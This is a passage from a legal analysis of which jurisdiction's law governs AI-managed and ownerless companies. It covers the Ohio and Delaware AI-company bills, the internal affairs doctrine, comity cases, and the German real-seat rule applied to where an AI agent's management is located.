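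An Argentine automated company could fall outside section 1357.04. If humans hold its offices and an AI agent does the work, no AI system is an officer, even when the humans accept whatever the agent proposes. Missouri's wording about final decision-making authority would come closer to covering such a company.

### When a statute does not mention foreign companies

House Bill 469 bans AI managers in "any" legal entity but does not specify whether that includes entities formed outside Ohio. Courts can handle such a gap in several ways, which can lead to different results.

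One approach is to presume that a legislature regulates only what happens on its own territory. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australian investors who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued in New York under an American securities statute, alleging that some of the deception took place in Florida. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the statute did not clearly apply abroad and focused on where people bought and sold the shares. Many state courts apply a similar presumption to their own states' statutes, although the practice varies.

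The word "any" does not necessarily overcome this presumption. In *Small v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court held that a federal law against gun possession by people convicted "in any court" covered only convictions in American courts, so the defendant's Japanese conviction did not count. An Ohio judge could likewise read "any corporation" to mean any Ohio corporation. The analogy is weaker for a Delaware company than for an Argentine one, because *Small* distinguished American courts from foreign ones.

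The presumption also requires a court to decide where the regulated conduct happens. If section 1357.04 regulates appointing a manager, the AI-managed company did that in Delaware. If it regulates serving as one, the location is harder to determine. A human who manages a Columbus warehouse from an office in the city is serving in Ohio, but an AI agent may run on servers in several states, so the court would probably have to look at where its decisions take effect.

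Another way is to read the statute together with the forum's choice-of-law rules. Corporation statutes routinely refer to "directors" or "shareholders" without specifying which companies' directors or shareholders they mean. Ohio's rules on board meetings still don't govern every Delaware corporation with an office in Cleveland, because courts understand them as part of Ohio law, which applies only when a choice-of-law rule selects it. If section 1357.04 is a rule of this kind, it applies only to companies whose internal affairs Ohio law governs. Under the American *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, an influential summary by legal scholars and practitioners, a court should follow its own legislature's directive on choice of law if there is one, but House Bill 469 contains none.

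A legislature can expressly extend its rules to companies formed elsewhere, as California does by statute with some of its corporate rules for certain companies. Ohio's silence on the point is some evidence that its drafters did not mean to do the same, though they may never have considered the matter.

Finally, a court can treat a statute as an overriding mandatory rule, which applies whatever law otherwise governs the case. The best-known definition, in Article 9 of the EU's Rome I Regulation on the law governing contracts, describes these as rules a country regards as crucial for safeguarding its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organization. The regulation excludes questions of company law, so a European court could apply the definition to a ban on AI managers only by analogy.

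The *Ingmar* case (2000) shows how such a rule works. A sales agent in Britain and a Californian company had chosen California law for their contract. The European Court of Justice held that the agent could still rely on the European rules on compensation at the end of an agency contract, because the agent had worked in a member state. The contract remained valid, and California law presumably still governed the rest of it.

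A court applying an overriding mandatory rule starts with its own statute and asks whether the case falls within it, whereas the public-policy exception lets a court reject foreign law because of its result. American courts seldom use the European term "overriding mandatory rule," but they can reach a similar result by finding that a regulatory statute was meant to cover everyone who does business in the state.

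Of the enacted laws, Utah's comes closest to this form. It applies "notwithstanding any other provision of law" and is addressed directly to courts, so a judge could hardly avoid it by citing a choice-of-law rule. But it covers only personhood for AI systems. In Ohio's bill, the equivalent phrase introduces only the declaration that AI systems are nonsentient and does not appear in the section on company office.

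### Two readings of section 1357.04

A LessWrong post, *Ohio House Bill 469*, raises the question of how the bill would affect out-of-state corporations. No court has ruled on this because the bill has not passed.

On the narrow reading, section 1357.04 governs only how Ohio companies organize themselves. A Delaware AIC could keep its AI manager and do business in Ohio, because Delaware law decides who manages it. This reading rests mainly on two points: the bill does not mention foreign companies, and states have long left such matters to the state of formation. Section 1357.11(B), which stops companies from using exemptions under "Ohio law" to avoid responsibility for harm caused by AI, also suggests that the drafters had Ohio companies in mind. This is only slight evidence, because an Ohio court would also be applying Ohio law, through its choice-of-law rules, when it respected a foreign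 company's limited liability.

On the broad reading, the section regulates the use of AI in Ohio's economy and covers any company active there. The phrase "any corporation, partnership, or other legal entity" is wide enough to include them all. The bill would also place the section in the part of Ohio's code on commercial transactions, not with the statutes on corporations. The narrow reading would let Ohio businesses avoid the ban as easily as New York corporations once avoided theirs by taking New Jersey charters.

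The narrow reading seems somewhat stronger. Claggett's aim is to make a human answer for harm, and section 1357.06 already makes the owner or user of an AI system responsible for the harm it causes. That rule can apply to an accident in an Ohio warehouse whatever law governs the company's management, so a court would not need to cancel a Delaware appointment to achieve that aim. The argument is less convincing for the ownerless company. The company itself may own its AI system, which would leave no human to answer for the harm. Section 1357.07 requires owners to oversee their AI systems, but this company would have only the AI system to oversee itself.

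Even under the broad reading, both companies would still exist, because Section 1357.04 voids the manager's appointment but not the company itself. For the AI-managed company, the consequences could be fairly mild. The Delaware draft lets the member take over when there is no manager, and a human could then sign for the sale of the warehouse. The ownerless company has nobody to take over. If it sued its bank, the bank could accept that the company exists and still argue that no one with authority had decided to sue.

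## The incorporation rule and the internal affairs doctrine

The narrow reading of Ohio's bill assumes that an Ohio court would leave the management of a Delaware company to Delaware law. American courts have long done this for ordinary companies. Under the incorporation rule, they accept that a company exists if the law of the place where it was formed created it. Under the internal affairs doctrine, they apply the same law to relations among the company, its owners and its managers. Both rules favor an AI-run company from a permissive state. But they are the forum state's own rules, so its legislature can change them within constitutional limits.

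### Recognition by comity

The leading American case began with an unpaid bill of exchange, a written order to pay money that merchants bought and sold. An agent of the Bank of Augusta, a Georgia corporation, bought the bill in Mobile, Alabama, with the bank's funds. When the bank sued for payment, the defendant, Joseph Earle, argued that a Georgia corporation had no power to make a contract in Alabama, and the trial judge agreed. According to the Federal Judicial Center, supporters of states' rights welcomed the ruling, although it threatened interstate commerce.

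In *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839), the Supreme Court reversed the ruling. Chief Justice Taney accepted that a corporation has no legal existence outside the state that created it and "cannot migrate to another sovereignty". But a human being in Georgia can make a contract in Alabama through an agent without going there, and Taney saw no reason why a corporation could not do the same if Alabama permitted it. The permission came from comity, the voluntary respect that one state gives another's laws. Taney presumed that a state extends comity to foreign corporations until it indicates otherwise. Alabama's courts already let foreign corporations sue, and he thought the power to contract followed from that, since a corporation that sues has to hire a lawyer and may want to settle.

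Earle's main evidence of a contrary policy was Alabama's constitution, which tightly restricted the state's own banks and reserved at least two-fifths of their stock for the state. Taney held that this did not show that Alabama wanted to keep foreign banks from buying bills. Alabama might have wanted the competition, or hoped that other states would treat its banks generously in return. Pennsylvania and New York, by contrast, had statutes expressly prohibiting foreign corporations from writing fire insurance. Taney also pointed out that Alabama had not complained, and that the objection came from people who had taken part in the transactions.

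Much of this would help the AI-managed company. A forum that bans AI managers in its own companies does not necessarily object to foreign companies that have them. A bank that refused to pay out the ownerless company's deposit would be in much the same position as Earle. However, Taney allowed a state to end the presumption by declaring its will, and he added that the general scope of a state's legislation can make some policies evident without a specific statute. A forum that had denied AI systems personhood, property and company office would have a more evident policy on AI than Alabama had on foreign banks.

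By 1971, when the American Law Institute published the *Restatement (Second) of Conflict of Laws*, the presumption had become a fairly firm set of rules. Under section 296, a corporation must meet the requirements of the state where it incorporates, wherever it plans to operate. Under section 297, other states will recognize the incorporation. Section 302 applies the law of the state of incorporation to internal affairs, except in the unusual case where another state has a more significant relationship to the parties and the particular issue. Section 297 has no matching exception. A court that followed the Restatement could therefore apply Ohio law to decide who manages a Delaware company, but it would still have to accept that the company exists.

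English courts reach similar results. Taney noted that they had let foreign corporations sue since a 1729 case involving the Dutch West India Company. The modern authority is *Lazard Brothers v. Midland Bank* (1933). Lazard had won an English judgment against a Moscow bank and tried to collect it from money held at Midland. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found that Soviet law had dissolved the Moscow bank before Lazard sued, so the judgment was void. A foreign company exists in England because its home law created it, and it stops existing when that law dissolves it. An English court faced with a memberless LLC would therefore have to decide whether the LLC statute had already dissolved it.

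In *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim* (1991), a fund created by a treaty among Arab states sued its former director-general over money it accused him of taking. Parliament had never given the treaty effect in English law, but the House of Lords allowed the suit because the United Arab Emirates, where the fund had its headquarters, had made it a legal person by decree. The fund did not need to resemble an English company. The decision gives some support to recognizing an ownerless company, but the fund had states as members and humans in charge, so the judges did not have to consider a body with neither.

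### How clearly a statute must override the doctrine

The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, considered in 2025 what a legislature must do to displace the internal affairs doctrine. Ezrasons, a New York corporation, was a beneficial owner of shares in Barclays, an English bank holding company headquartered in London. As a beneficial owner, it had the economic benefit of the shares but did not appear on the company's register of members. Ezrasons brought a derivative action, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, against almost four dozen current and former directors and officers and a New York affiliate. English law lets only registered members bring such an action.

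Ezrasons relied on two sections of New York's Business Corporation Law. Section 626(a) lets beneficial owners sue in the right of "a domestic or foreign corporation", and section 1319(a)(2) lists section 626 among the provisions that apply to foreign corporations doing business in New York.

Cannataro (2025), writing for the majority in *Ezrasons, Inc. v Rudd*, held that English law applied and barred the action. A legislature can override the doctrine, but courts will not infer that intent unless the statute makes it unmistakable. Cannataro read the words "domestic or foreign" as confirming only that New York courts could hear such cases, not as directing them to prefer New York law when the two laws conflict. He contrasted this wording with section 1317, which makes directors and officers of foreign corporations doing business in New York subject to certain liabilities "to the same extent"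 as those of a local corporation.

Chief Judge Rowan Wilson, the only dissenter, thought the statute plainly allowed the action. He also disputed the majority's history, arguing that when the legislature passed these sections in 1961, the internal affairs doctrine only allowed courts to decline to hear cases about foreign corporations. In his view, the legislature had no choice-of-law rule to override, so it made no sense to require clear words overriding one. Cannataro answered that courts had declined such cases largely because they believed the law of the place of incorporation governed them.

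Ohio's House Bill 469 would probably fail the majority's test. New York's statute expressly mentioned foreign corporations and still did not displace English law, while section 1357.04 of the Ohio bill refers only to "any" legal entity. Wilson's historical argument would not help the bill either, because the doctrine was well established as a choice-of-law rule by the time Claggett introduced it. However, an Ohio court does not have to follow New York, and it could distinguish the case because New York's section 626(a) gives shareholders permission to sue, whereas section 1357.04 is a prohibition, and legislatures often intend prohibitions to cover everyone in the state.

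Cannataro gives two main reasons for the doctrine. It saves a corporation from conflicting demands by several states, and it respects the shareholders' choice of law. An AIC could face such conflicting demands. If it dismissed its AI manager to comply with Ohio law, a Delaware court could dissolve it for having none. The second reason also applies to the AI-managed company, which has a member who chose Delaware law, but not to the ownerless company, which has no shareholders whose choice a court could respect.

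### Internal and external affairs

The doctrine covers only internal affairs, which the Restatement defines as relations among the corporation and "its shareholders, directors, officers or agents" (quoted in Buccola 2018, *Opportunism and Internal Affairs*). These include voting, the election of directors and managers' duties to the company. When a company does something an individual could also do, such as signing a lease or injuring a cyclist, section 301 of the Restatement applies the same choice-of-law rules as for an individual. Land ownership and local rules on safety or licensing also fall outside the doctrine.

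According to *Dormancy and Delaware* (2026), a note in the Harvard Law Review, the category of internal affairs has narrowed over time to corporate governance, as employees and creditors gained protections under other bodies of law.

Appointing a manager would ordinarily be an internal affair, because it concerns the relationship between the company and its manager and directly involves no outsider. In the Delaware draft, the member designates an AI agent to run the company. A forum could still argue that its ban on AI managers protects the public and has little to do with corporate governance. A close parallel is the California statute that Ann Lipton discusses in Oxford Law Blogs' *New Challenges to the Internal Affairs Doctrine*, which required public companies headquartered in the state to have a minimum number of women directors, wherever they were incorporated. California first justified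 the requirement as good for shareholders, but invoked civil rights when it extended the requirement to race and sexual orientation. At least one lawsuit challenged the statute under the internal affairs doctrine. A California trial court struck the statute down in 2022 for violating equal protection, so the ruling did not settle whether a state can choose who sits on a foreign corporation's board.

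Lipton traces such disputes to two incompatible theories of what a company is. One treats it as a creation of its home state, which necessarily sets its terms. No other state can change those terms, but the category of internal affairs must stay small, or the home state could frustrate regulation elsewhere. The other theory treats a company as a contract among investors and managers. They can put almost anything in the contract, but another state can override a term if its interest is materially greater. Under the creation theory, an AI manager is part of what Delaware created when it allowed the AIC, whereas under the contract theory, a forum with a strong enough interest could reject the manager.

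The AI agent's authority to sign contracts is partly an internal matter and partly a matter of the company's dealings with outsiders. Suppose the agent signs a five-year lease with a landlord in Columbus, Ohio, and the company later says the agent lacked the power to sign it. Whether the company gave the agent that power is an internal question. Taney required a foreign corporation to show that the law that created it authorized its contracts and the agents who made them. In *Russian Reinsurance Co. v. Stoddard* (1925), which Cannataro quotes, New York's highest court said that when someone challenges the directors' authority to represent a corporation or to sue, the court looks to the corporation's charter and the law of its home. But the landlord could also argue that the company led outsiders to believe the agent had authority. That argument concerns the company's dealings with outsiders,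 so ordinary choice-of-law rules would probably lead to Ohio law.

The *Russian Reinsurance* approach would help the ownerless company if its bank argued that nobody had validly decided to sue. The law of the state of formation would determine whether software could make that decision under the operating agreement. The forum's ban on AI managers would matter only if it displaced that law. The internal affairs doctrine does not affect procedural law, so the company would still have to follow the forum's procedure, and a court could require a human lawyer to appear for it.

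Limited liability is harder to classify as an internal affair because it directly affects outsiders. If the AI-managed company's van hits a cyclist in Ohio and the company cannot pay, the cyclist will want to recover from the member. Ohio law would probably govern whether the company was negligent. Under section 307 of the Restatement, however, the law of the state of incorporation determines whether shareholders are liable for the corporation's debts, and courts generally treat an LLC's members the same way. The cyclist would therefore need a basis in Delaware law for reaching the member's assets. The ownerless company has no member to pursue under any state's law.

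Buccola explains why the law singles out shareholders' relations with the company. If the law of each shareholder's home state applied, he argues, shares would move to states that gave shareholders strong rights to withdraw money or take control, and corporations would struggle to keep the capital they had raised. Customers and workers have less opportunity to exploit differences between states, because they would have to move. On this theory, the doctrine's scope depends on how easily shares can be transferred. That weakens the case for applying it to the test companies, since the AI-managed company has a single member and the ownerless company has no shares to sell. But Buccola is explaining the doctrine's economic function, and he does not claim that the judges who developed it had this purpose in mind.

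### Section 81-104 of the Delaware draft

The Delaware House of Representatives' draft has its own clause on governing law, section 81-104. Under this clause, Delaware law governs:

- the internal affairs of an AIC
- a member's liability for the AIC's debts
- all matters relating to a contract to which the AIC is a party, unless the contract provides otherwise
- the AIC's liability in tort, unless choice-of-law principles require otherwise.

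A court in another state would start from its own choice-of-law rules, which would normally lead it to apply Delaware law to internal affairs and member liability.

The claim over contracts is much more ambitious. Suppose an AIC buys ten forklifts from an Ohio dealer, who delivers them to the Columbus warehouse. The contract does not mention governing law, so Section 81-104 selects Delaware law. Under the Restatement's approach, an Ohio court would look for a choice made by the parties and, if it found none, apply the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the transaction, which is probably Ohio. A statute enacted by the buyer's home state is a poor substitute for the dealer's agreement to Delaware law.

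Open Casebook observes that American courts generally apply the law chosen in a contract only if the deal or one of the parties has a real link to the chosen state, or the parties had another sensible reason for choosing it. Corporate law has no such requirement, so a company can incorporate in a state where it does nothing else. An AIC could probably satisfy the contract test by writing Delaware law into its agreements, because it was formed there. But section 81-104 would extend the freedom corporations have over their internal affairs to sales and leases in which the other side never chose Delaware law.

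The draft partly avoids the problem through provisions meant to keep disputes in Delaware. During the sandbox, an AIC must warn the other party that dealing with it counts as consent to Delaware's jurisdiction and to the Delaware Court of Chancery as the exclusive forum. The required warnings do not include the rule that Delaware law governs the contract. AICs may test their services only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities and not individuals, so those affected would mostly be other businesses. Someone outside the transaction, such as an injured cyclist, is not a counterparty and has not consented to Delaware's jurisdiction or to the exclusive forum.

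A bank in the forum would probably avoid the clause by choosing its own state's law in the account agreement. Some courts have gone further and let contracts displace the internal affairs doctrine. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Rethinking the Internal Affairs Rule* describes *Pentacon BV v. Vanderhaegen*, in which investors in a Belgian company accused several individuals of fraud. A federal court in New York applied New York law to claims about fiduciary duties because the investors' share redemption agreement chose that law and excluded conflict-of-laws rules. An investor uneasy about an AI manager might use a similar choice-of-law clause to bring the manager's duties under a more familiar law.

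On torts, the draft is subject to ordinary choice-of-law rules, so it would change little outside Delaware. Some of its other provisions could therefore be less useful than they look. For example, Section 81-103 presumes that an AI agent intended the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen, which would help someone prove fraud. But if Ohio law governed the claim, an Ohio court would probably use Ohio's test of intent and have to decide for itself how that test applies to software.

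Section 81-104 does not mention property or regulation, so it does not displace a forum's rules on who may own a warehouse or what AI systems may do there.

### Companies foreign in form only

American courts have been reluctant to disregard a foreign company's charter, even when the company does all its business in the forum. Wilson's dissent recounts *Merrick v. Van Santvoord* (1866), in which a Connecticut steamboat company was towing a canal boat up the Hudson when the boat hit a rock and sank. The owners sued one of the company's shareholders. A lower court held that the company had migrated to New York and become a partnership there, which made the shareholder personally liable. The Court of Appeals disagreed and respected the Connecticut charter, though it acknowledged that New York's legislature could change the rules of comity.

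Some jurisdictions apply parts of their own company law to foreign companies with strong local ties. LoPucki's *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), an article on companies without human controllers, lists California, Japan and India among them.

Section 2115 of California's Corporations Code covers a foreign corporation if more than half of its business is in California, measured by property, payroll and sales, and people with California addresses hold more than half of its voting shares. The corporation remains a foreign corporation, but California law replaces its home state's law on certain subjects, including the election of directors, their duty of care and some shareholder votes. The section exempts corporations listed on major stock exchanges.

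Delaware's courts do not accept that another state's law can govern the internal affairs of a Delaware corporation. In *VantagePoint v. Examen* (2005), Examen, a Delaware corporation, planned a merger. VantagePoint, an investment fund, owned enough of Examen's preferred stock to block the merger if preferred shareholders voted separately, as California law required. Delaware law let all the shares vote together. Examen sued in Delaware, VantagePoint then sued in California, and the California court waited for the Delaware ruling. The Delaware Supreme Court held that only Delaware law applied. *Dormancy and Delaware* adds that the court has treated the internal affairs doctrine as constitutionally required, a position the US Supreme Court has not adopted. An AI-run company with a similar dispute would have an obvious reason to sue first where it is incorporated.

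Ohio could copy section 2115 and ban AI managers in foreign companies that operate mainly in Ohio, but California's criteria would not work well for the two test companies. If the AI-managed company is an AIC, its sole member is a Delaware entity, which may have no Ohio address even if Ohioans own it. The ownerless company has no voting shares to count. A legislature would need a different measure, such as the location of the company's assets or of the people it deals with.

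LoPucki doubts that rules like section 2115 would restrain a company run by software. They regulate shareholder meetings and elections, which hardly matter if the shareholders and directors just follow the software's instructions. The home state would still decide how much the company had to disclose about who controls it. This is a fair criticism of section 2115 as it stands, but it applies less to a statute that directly prohibits AI managers.

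Article 821 of Japan's Companies Act prohibits a foreign company from trading continuously in Japan if it has its head office there or exists mainly to do business there. Anyone who trades in breach of this rule is liable to the other party together with the company. The company continues to exist, and its creditors have another person to sue. If an AI ran the company, it would be unclear who had done the trading. The AI agent is not a person and has no assets, so a Japanese court might treat whoever deployed it as the trader. If an ownerless company had deployed the agent itself, the creditor could have only the company to sue.

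Other jurisdictions override the doctrine only on managers' liability. LoPucki notes that Swiss law governs the liability of those who act for a foreign company managed in or from Switzerland, and that New York applies some of its rules on directors' liability to foreign corporations doing business there. Such rules suit a forum that mainly wants a human to answer for harm, but they have little effect if no human holds office.

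### Can any single state limit AI control?

If states continue to defer to the law of the place of formation, a founder can avoid a ban on algorithmic control by forming the company in a state that allows it. LoPucki argues that this makes it virtually impossible for any government to regulate such control. States earn money from incorporations, which encourages them to offer permissive laws. If the state of incorporation becomes stricter, the company can move its registration without moving its assets or staff.

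A company can move to another jurisdiction by selling its assets to a new company there and dissolving, by merging into a company there, or by filing papers to convert into a local company. Delaware and Nevada also let a company from outside the United States become a local company while it continues to exist under its original law, so it can prepare an exit in advance. LoPucki surveyed eight jurisdictions outside the United States, including Germany, India and the Cayman Islands, and found that six had at least one route in and one route out. China and Japan had neither. LoPucki concludes that rules against companies run by algorithms could not be effective until nearly all jurisdictions adopted them.

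This assumes that some state would want these companies, and the financial case for that is weaker than it looks. According to *Dormancy and Delaware*, incorporations and related business brought in more than 28 percent of Delaware's net revenue by 2022. Nearly all of that came from ordinary companies, which value the state's expert courts and familiar law. If Delaware became known as a haven for companies that nobody controls, it could risk that income for a small amount of new business. Delaware's draft is consistent with caution about this risk. It limits the application fee to covering the sandbox's costs and requires an AIC to tell counterparties that Delaware does not endorse what the AIC is testing.

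The reply is persuasive about Delaware but less so about a small jurisdiction with little reputation to lose. The leading state has also changed before. New Jersey led the market for charters until it tightened its law in 1913, and Delaware took over. LoPucki's argument requires only one or two permissive jurisdictions, as long as the rest of the world recognizes the companies they create.

That last condition is the weakest part of the argument. LoPucki accepts that a government can seize assets on its territory and require companies to follow its rules if they want to do business there. He observes that governments have mostly chosen not to regulate foreign companies this way, but they could change that choice. The ownerless company can move its registration from Virginia to the Cayman Islands in a few steps, but its warehouse stays in Columbus and its trademark on the forum's register.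 LoPucki's argument is much stronger for a company that sells software online and keeps its money elsewhere, because the forum may have nothing to seize and may never discover that an AI system is in charge.

### A rule or a standard

Courts could also limit this kind of avoidance without new legislation. Sterk (2026), in *Internal Affairs Revisited*, argues that they should treat the internal affairs doctrine as a flexible standard, usually deferring to the state of incorporation but also considering the shareholder-protection policies of other states with a material interest in the corporation. He wants courts to be open to another state's law when a business has reincorporated, has incorporated abroad, or operates in only one state but is incorporated elsewhere. He considers this consistent with precedent, because courts have tended to describe the doctrine as absolute in cases where applying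 it did not frustrate the policies of a more closely connected state.

If the AI-managed company's only business were the Columbus warehouse, it would fit Sterk's description of a company that operates in one state and incorporates in another. But his proposal is meant to protect shareholders, and a ban on AI managers mainly protects other people. The company's member chose the AI agent and presumably does not want Ohio's protection. Lipton would go further and weigh the policies of states more closely connected to the business or its constituents, who could include workers and creditors.

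The New York Court of Appeals reaffirmed the internal affairs doctrine in *Eccles v. Shamrock Capital Advisors* (2024), a suit by shareholders of FanDuel, a company incorporated in Scotland. The court described the doctrine as applying "with rare exception" and did not replace it with a balancing test. Transnational Litigation Blog reports that conflict-of-laws scholars supported such a test and corporate law scholars opposed it.

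The main drawback of a flexible standard is uncertainty. A landlord who signs a lease with the AI-managed company needs to know at signing whether its manager has authority, and cannot wait for a court to weigh Ohio's interests against Delaware's. This is a good reason to keep the rule firm for ordinary contracts, where outsiders rely on the manager's power to sign. That reason is weaker when the forum's own officials challenge the company before it has signed anything.

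The existing doctrine allows some exceptions, and the ownerless company fits the Restatement's "unusual case" better than the AI-managed one does. It has no owners whose choice of law a court would upset, and its only connection with its home state may be a filing. An Ohio court could therefore apply Delaware law to the question of who manages the AI-managed company and Ohio law to the ownerless company, even if the same software ran both.

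## The real-seat rule and where an AI-run company has its seat

German courts follow the incorporation rule for companies from other EU states, as the European Court of Justice required in *Überseering* (2002), and for most American companies, under a 1954 treaty. For nearly all others they use the real-seat rule, under which a company is subject to the law of the place where it is actually managed. If its founder registers it in a permissive state but runs it from Berlin, German company law applies.

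According to Doré, the real-seat rule emerged in continental Europe in the mid-nineteenth century, and one account treats it as a response by France and Belgium to the loss of incorporation business to England. Supporters of the rule assume that most of a company's shareholders, creditors, employees and suppliers are near its headquarters, so the state there should set the rules for the company. Germany had several safeguards to protect, and Baelz and Baldwin (2002), in *The End of the Real Seat Theory (Sitztheorie)*, mention strict capital rules (at least €25,000 for a GmbH), strong rights for minority shareholders and a role for employees in management.

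A German court applies the rule in four steps:

1. It finds the company's seat, meaning the place of its actual management.
2. It applies the law of that place.
3. It checks whether the company was set up as that law requires. If the seat is in Germany, a foreign company almost always fails, because a GmbH comes into existence only when it enters the German commercial register.
4. It denies the company the status it claims and treats it as whatever unregistered form of business fits the facts.

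### The 1986 definition

The German definition of the seat comes from a 1986 judgment of the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), the country's highest civil court. In Baelz and Baldwin's translation, the seat is the place "where the fundamental governance decisions are effectively transformed into ongoing managerial acts". The Hamburg Court of Appeal (OLG Hamburg) gives a fuller wording in *11 U 231/04* (2007), which begins with the place where the management and the bodies appointed to represent the company do their work. The BGH drew on the scholar Sandrock, who separated the big policy decisions from the daily administration that puts them into effect, and only the place of that administration determines the seat.

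The Hamburg case shows how much this excludes. An Isle of Man company claimed €47.5 million from an account it said it had with the defendant. Its directors met on the island at least once a year to take the basic decisions. It also had a resident director and a company secretary there, and it drew up its accounts and filed its tax returns there. But two men in Germany wrote the letters and handled the lawsuit, which was the only business the company had left. The court held that the seat had moved to Germany on the day those men became directors.

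### Swiss and English companies run from Germany

The BGH confirmed the real-seat rule for companies from outside the EU in *II ZR 158/06* (2008), known as *Trabrennbahn* (a harness-racing track). A Swiss stock corporation had ended a lease and sued for the land, the rent and its lawyers' fees. The defendant said the corporation's real seat was in Germany. The appeal court thought this did not matter, because Swiss law was so close to EU law that Swiss companies deserved the same treatment as EU ones. The BGH disagreed because Switzerland had deliberately stayed out of the European Economic Area, and because an exception for it would force judges to compare every other country's law with European standards.

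The court assumed that the seat was in Germany, so the corporation could not exist there as a stock corporation unless it re-formed and entered the German register. As in its 2002 ruling, the court let the corporation sue as a German partnership, without limited liability. That form needs no registration, and one of the shareholders could represent the business. The court thought it unacceptable for a business active in Germany to be unable to acquire and enforce rights. The corporation then lost on the merits.

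Brexit brought many English limited companies under the same rule. In *29 U 2411/21 Kart* (2021), an online cosmetics retailer formed in Britain asked the Munich Court of Appeal (OLG München) for an injunction against price-fixing. To prove that its seat was in Britain, it produced an accountant's confirmation of its turnover and an invoice for bookkeeping and a tax return. Its British address was its accountants' address, and its website gave a post office box in Berlin. The court concluded that the seat was in Germany, where the closed list of company forms does not include the English limited company. The court accepted that German law would treat the business as belonging to its sole shareholder, but dismissed the application because the applicant was a company that no longer existed.

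Matthias Lehmann criticizes that last step in EAPIL's *Brexit Means Brexit* (2021), a post on a specialist blog, arguing that the court should at least have let the claimant correct its name. Burkhard Hess replied there that the company was badly advised and could sue again under the right name. Lehmann's argument seems stronger, since the Hamburg court had corrected the claimant's description and continued the case.

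In *II ZR 202/25* (July 2026), the BGH settled what happens under the real-seat rule to a foreign company with one shareholder. A creditor had won a judgment in 2018 against an English limited company run from Germany and against its sole shareholder. After Brexit, the creditor obtained permission to enforce the company's share of the judgment against the shareholder too. The court rejected the shareholder's objection, holding that the company no longer existed in Germany and that its assets and debts had passed to him as a sole trader. It also held that the trade agreement between the EU and Britain does not entitle British companies to the incorporation rule. German tax law can still treat such a company as a corporation, because tax status depends on a different test.

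### Which countries still use the rule

Germany plainly applies the real-seat rule. So does Austria, where the Supreme Court (OGH) has long looked to where companies from outside the EU actually have their main administration. Its 2022 ruling, *RS0134015*, treats a British limited company run from Austria as a civil-law partnership or, if it has only one owner, as that owner's business. Belgium abandoned the rule in its 2019 companies code, which made the registered office decisive. France, Italy, Luxembourg and Portugal appear on the lists of real-seat countries in Baelz and Baldwin (2002) and Doré (2004), but those lists are old and disagree about Spain, so they are poor evidence of the law in 2026.

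Germany has partly retreated from the real-seat rule. The justice ministry proposed in 2007 to write the incorporation rule into statute, but the BGH was still applying the real-seat rule nearly two decades later. A 2008 reform stopped requiring German companies to have their real seat in Germany (Kindler 2009, *Internationales Gesellschaftsrecht 2009*). A later reform replaced the real seat with the registered seat for registered partnerships (*Die Neuordnung des internationalen Personengesellschaftsrechts*). This change does not help a reclassified foreign company, because it becomes an unregistered partnership.

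### Where is an AI manager?

Suppose that Argentina passes its bill on automated companies and a founder forms the AI-managed company there, so that neither EU law nor the American treaty exempts it from the real-seat rule. Its registered office is in Buenos Aires. A Californian firm developed the AI agent, which runs on servers in Ireland. An employee of the company's sole member sets the agent's goals from Vienna and can shut it down. The company's warehouse is in Hamburg, where a local contractor signs papers and deals with tenants on the agent's instructions.

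Each of these places points to a different state's law. But a German court also applies that state's conflict-of-laws rules, which may refer it to the law of another state. In the Hamburg case, the company might once have had its seat in London. The court said this would have made no difference, because English law would have referred the court to the law of the Isle of Man, where the company was formed.

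| Possible seat | State selected first | Company law finally applied | How easily the company can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | Ireland | Argentine | In minutes, perhaps without knowing |
| Developer | California | Argentine | By switching to another firm's AI system |
| Human who sets the goals | Austria | Austrian | By giving the job to someone elsewhere |
| Place where outputs take effect | Germany | German | Only by moving the business itself |
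| Registered office | Argentina | Argentine | By refiling in another state |

The location of the servers is a poor test of a company's seat, even though the computation behind every decision happens there. Lehmann points out that German courts apply the rule to the company's current situation. If servers fixed the seat, the company's governing law could therefore change whenever a cloud provider moved the workload to a data center in another country. An agent running in three countries at once would have three seats. The test would also not serve the rule's purpose, because a company's creditors and workers have no particular connection with a data center.

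The developer is an even weaker candidate. A firm that supplies the software does not manage the company, any more than the maker of an accounting program manages its customers. The answer could change if the developer kept directing the agent day to day.

The 1986 definition makes it difficult for a court to place the seat in Vienna, even though the only human in charge is there. The definition developed as a way to disregard boards that met abroad once a year. Setting goals looks like the kind of policy decision that Sandrock excluded. KPMG Germany likewise explains that a sole shareholder's location is irrelevant unless the shareholder intervenes in ordinary business, and the power to shut the agent down is only a power to intervene. If the employee in Vienna had to approve every payment, the seat could well be in Austria, so the case for Vienna weakens as the company gives its agent more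 freedom.

Tax law offers a different approach. In VwGH's *85/15/0131* (1987), Austria's Administrative Court placed a company's management where the decisive will is formed and the necessary business measures are ordered. That test might point to Vienna, or even to the location of the servers. German tax law instead looks to the place of day-to-day management decisions, according to Chambers' *International Tax 2026* (2026). KPMG Germany regards the tax test as generally equivalent to the company-law one, but the Munich court refused to use tax definitions to find the seat. A tax office's ruling on where an AI-run company is managed would therefore have little influence on that court.

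Hamburg fits both the definition and its purpose best. The agent's decisions become leases, payments and letters there, and most of the people they affect are there too. A warehouse alone is not enough, since a human-run company with its head office in Zurich does not acquire a German seat by storing goods in Hamburg. In the decided cases, the courts relied on evidence of who wrote the letters, where replies were to go, and who dealt with the lawyers. On that evidence, the contractor in Hamburg could be the deciding factor. The company would answer that the contractor merely carries out instructions, and that the Munich court dismissed bookkeeping and similar secondary tasks as irrelevant. A court that accepted this argument would have ruled out every place where a human does anything for the company.

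### When no seat can be found

An AI-run company that sells software worldwide and has no office may have no identifiable seat. Where a company's seat cannot be identified, the Hamburg court applied a rebuttable presumption that it is in the state under whose law the company is recognizably organized. Under that presumption, the real-seat rule gives the same result as the incorporation rule.

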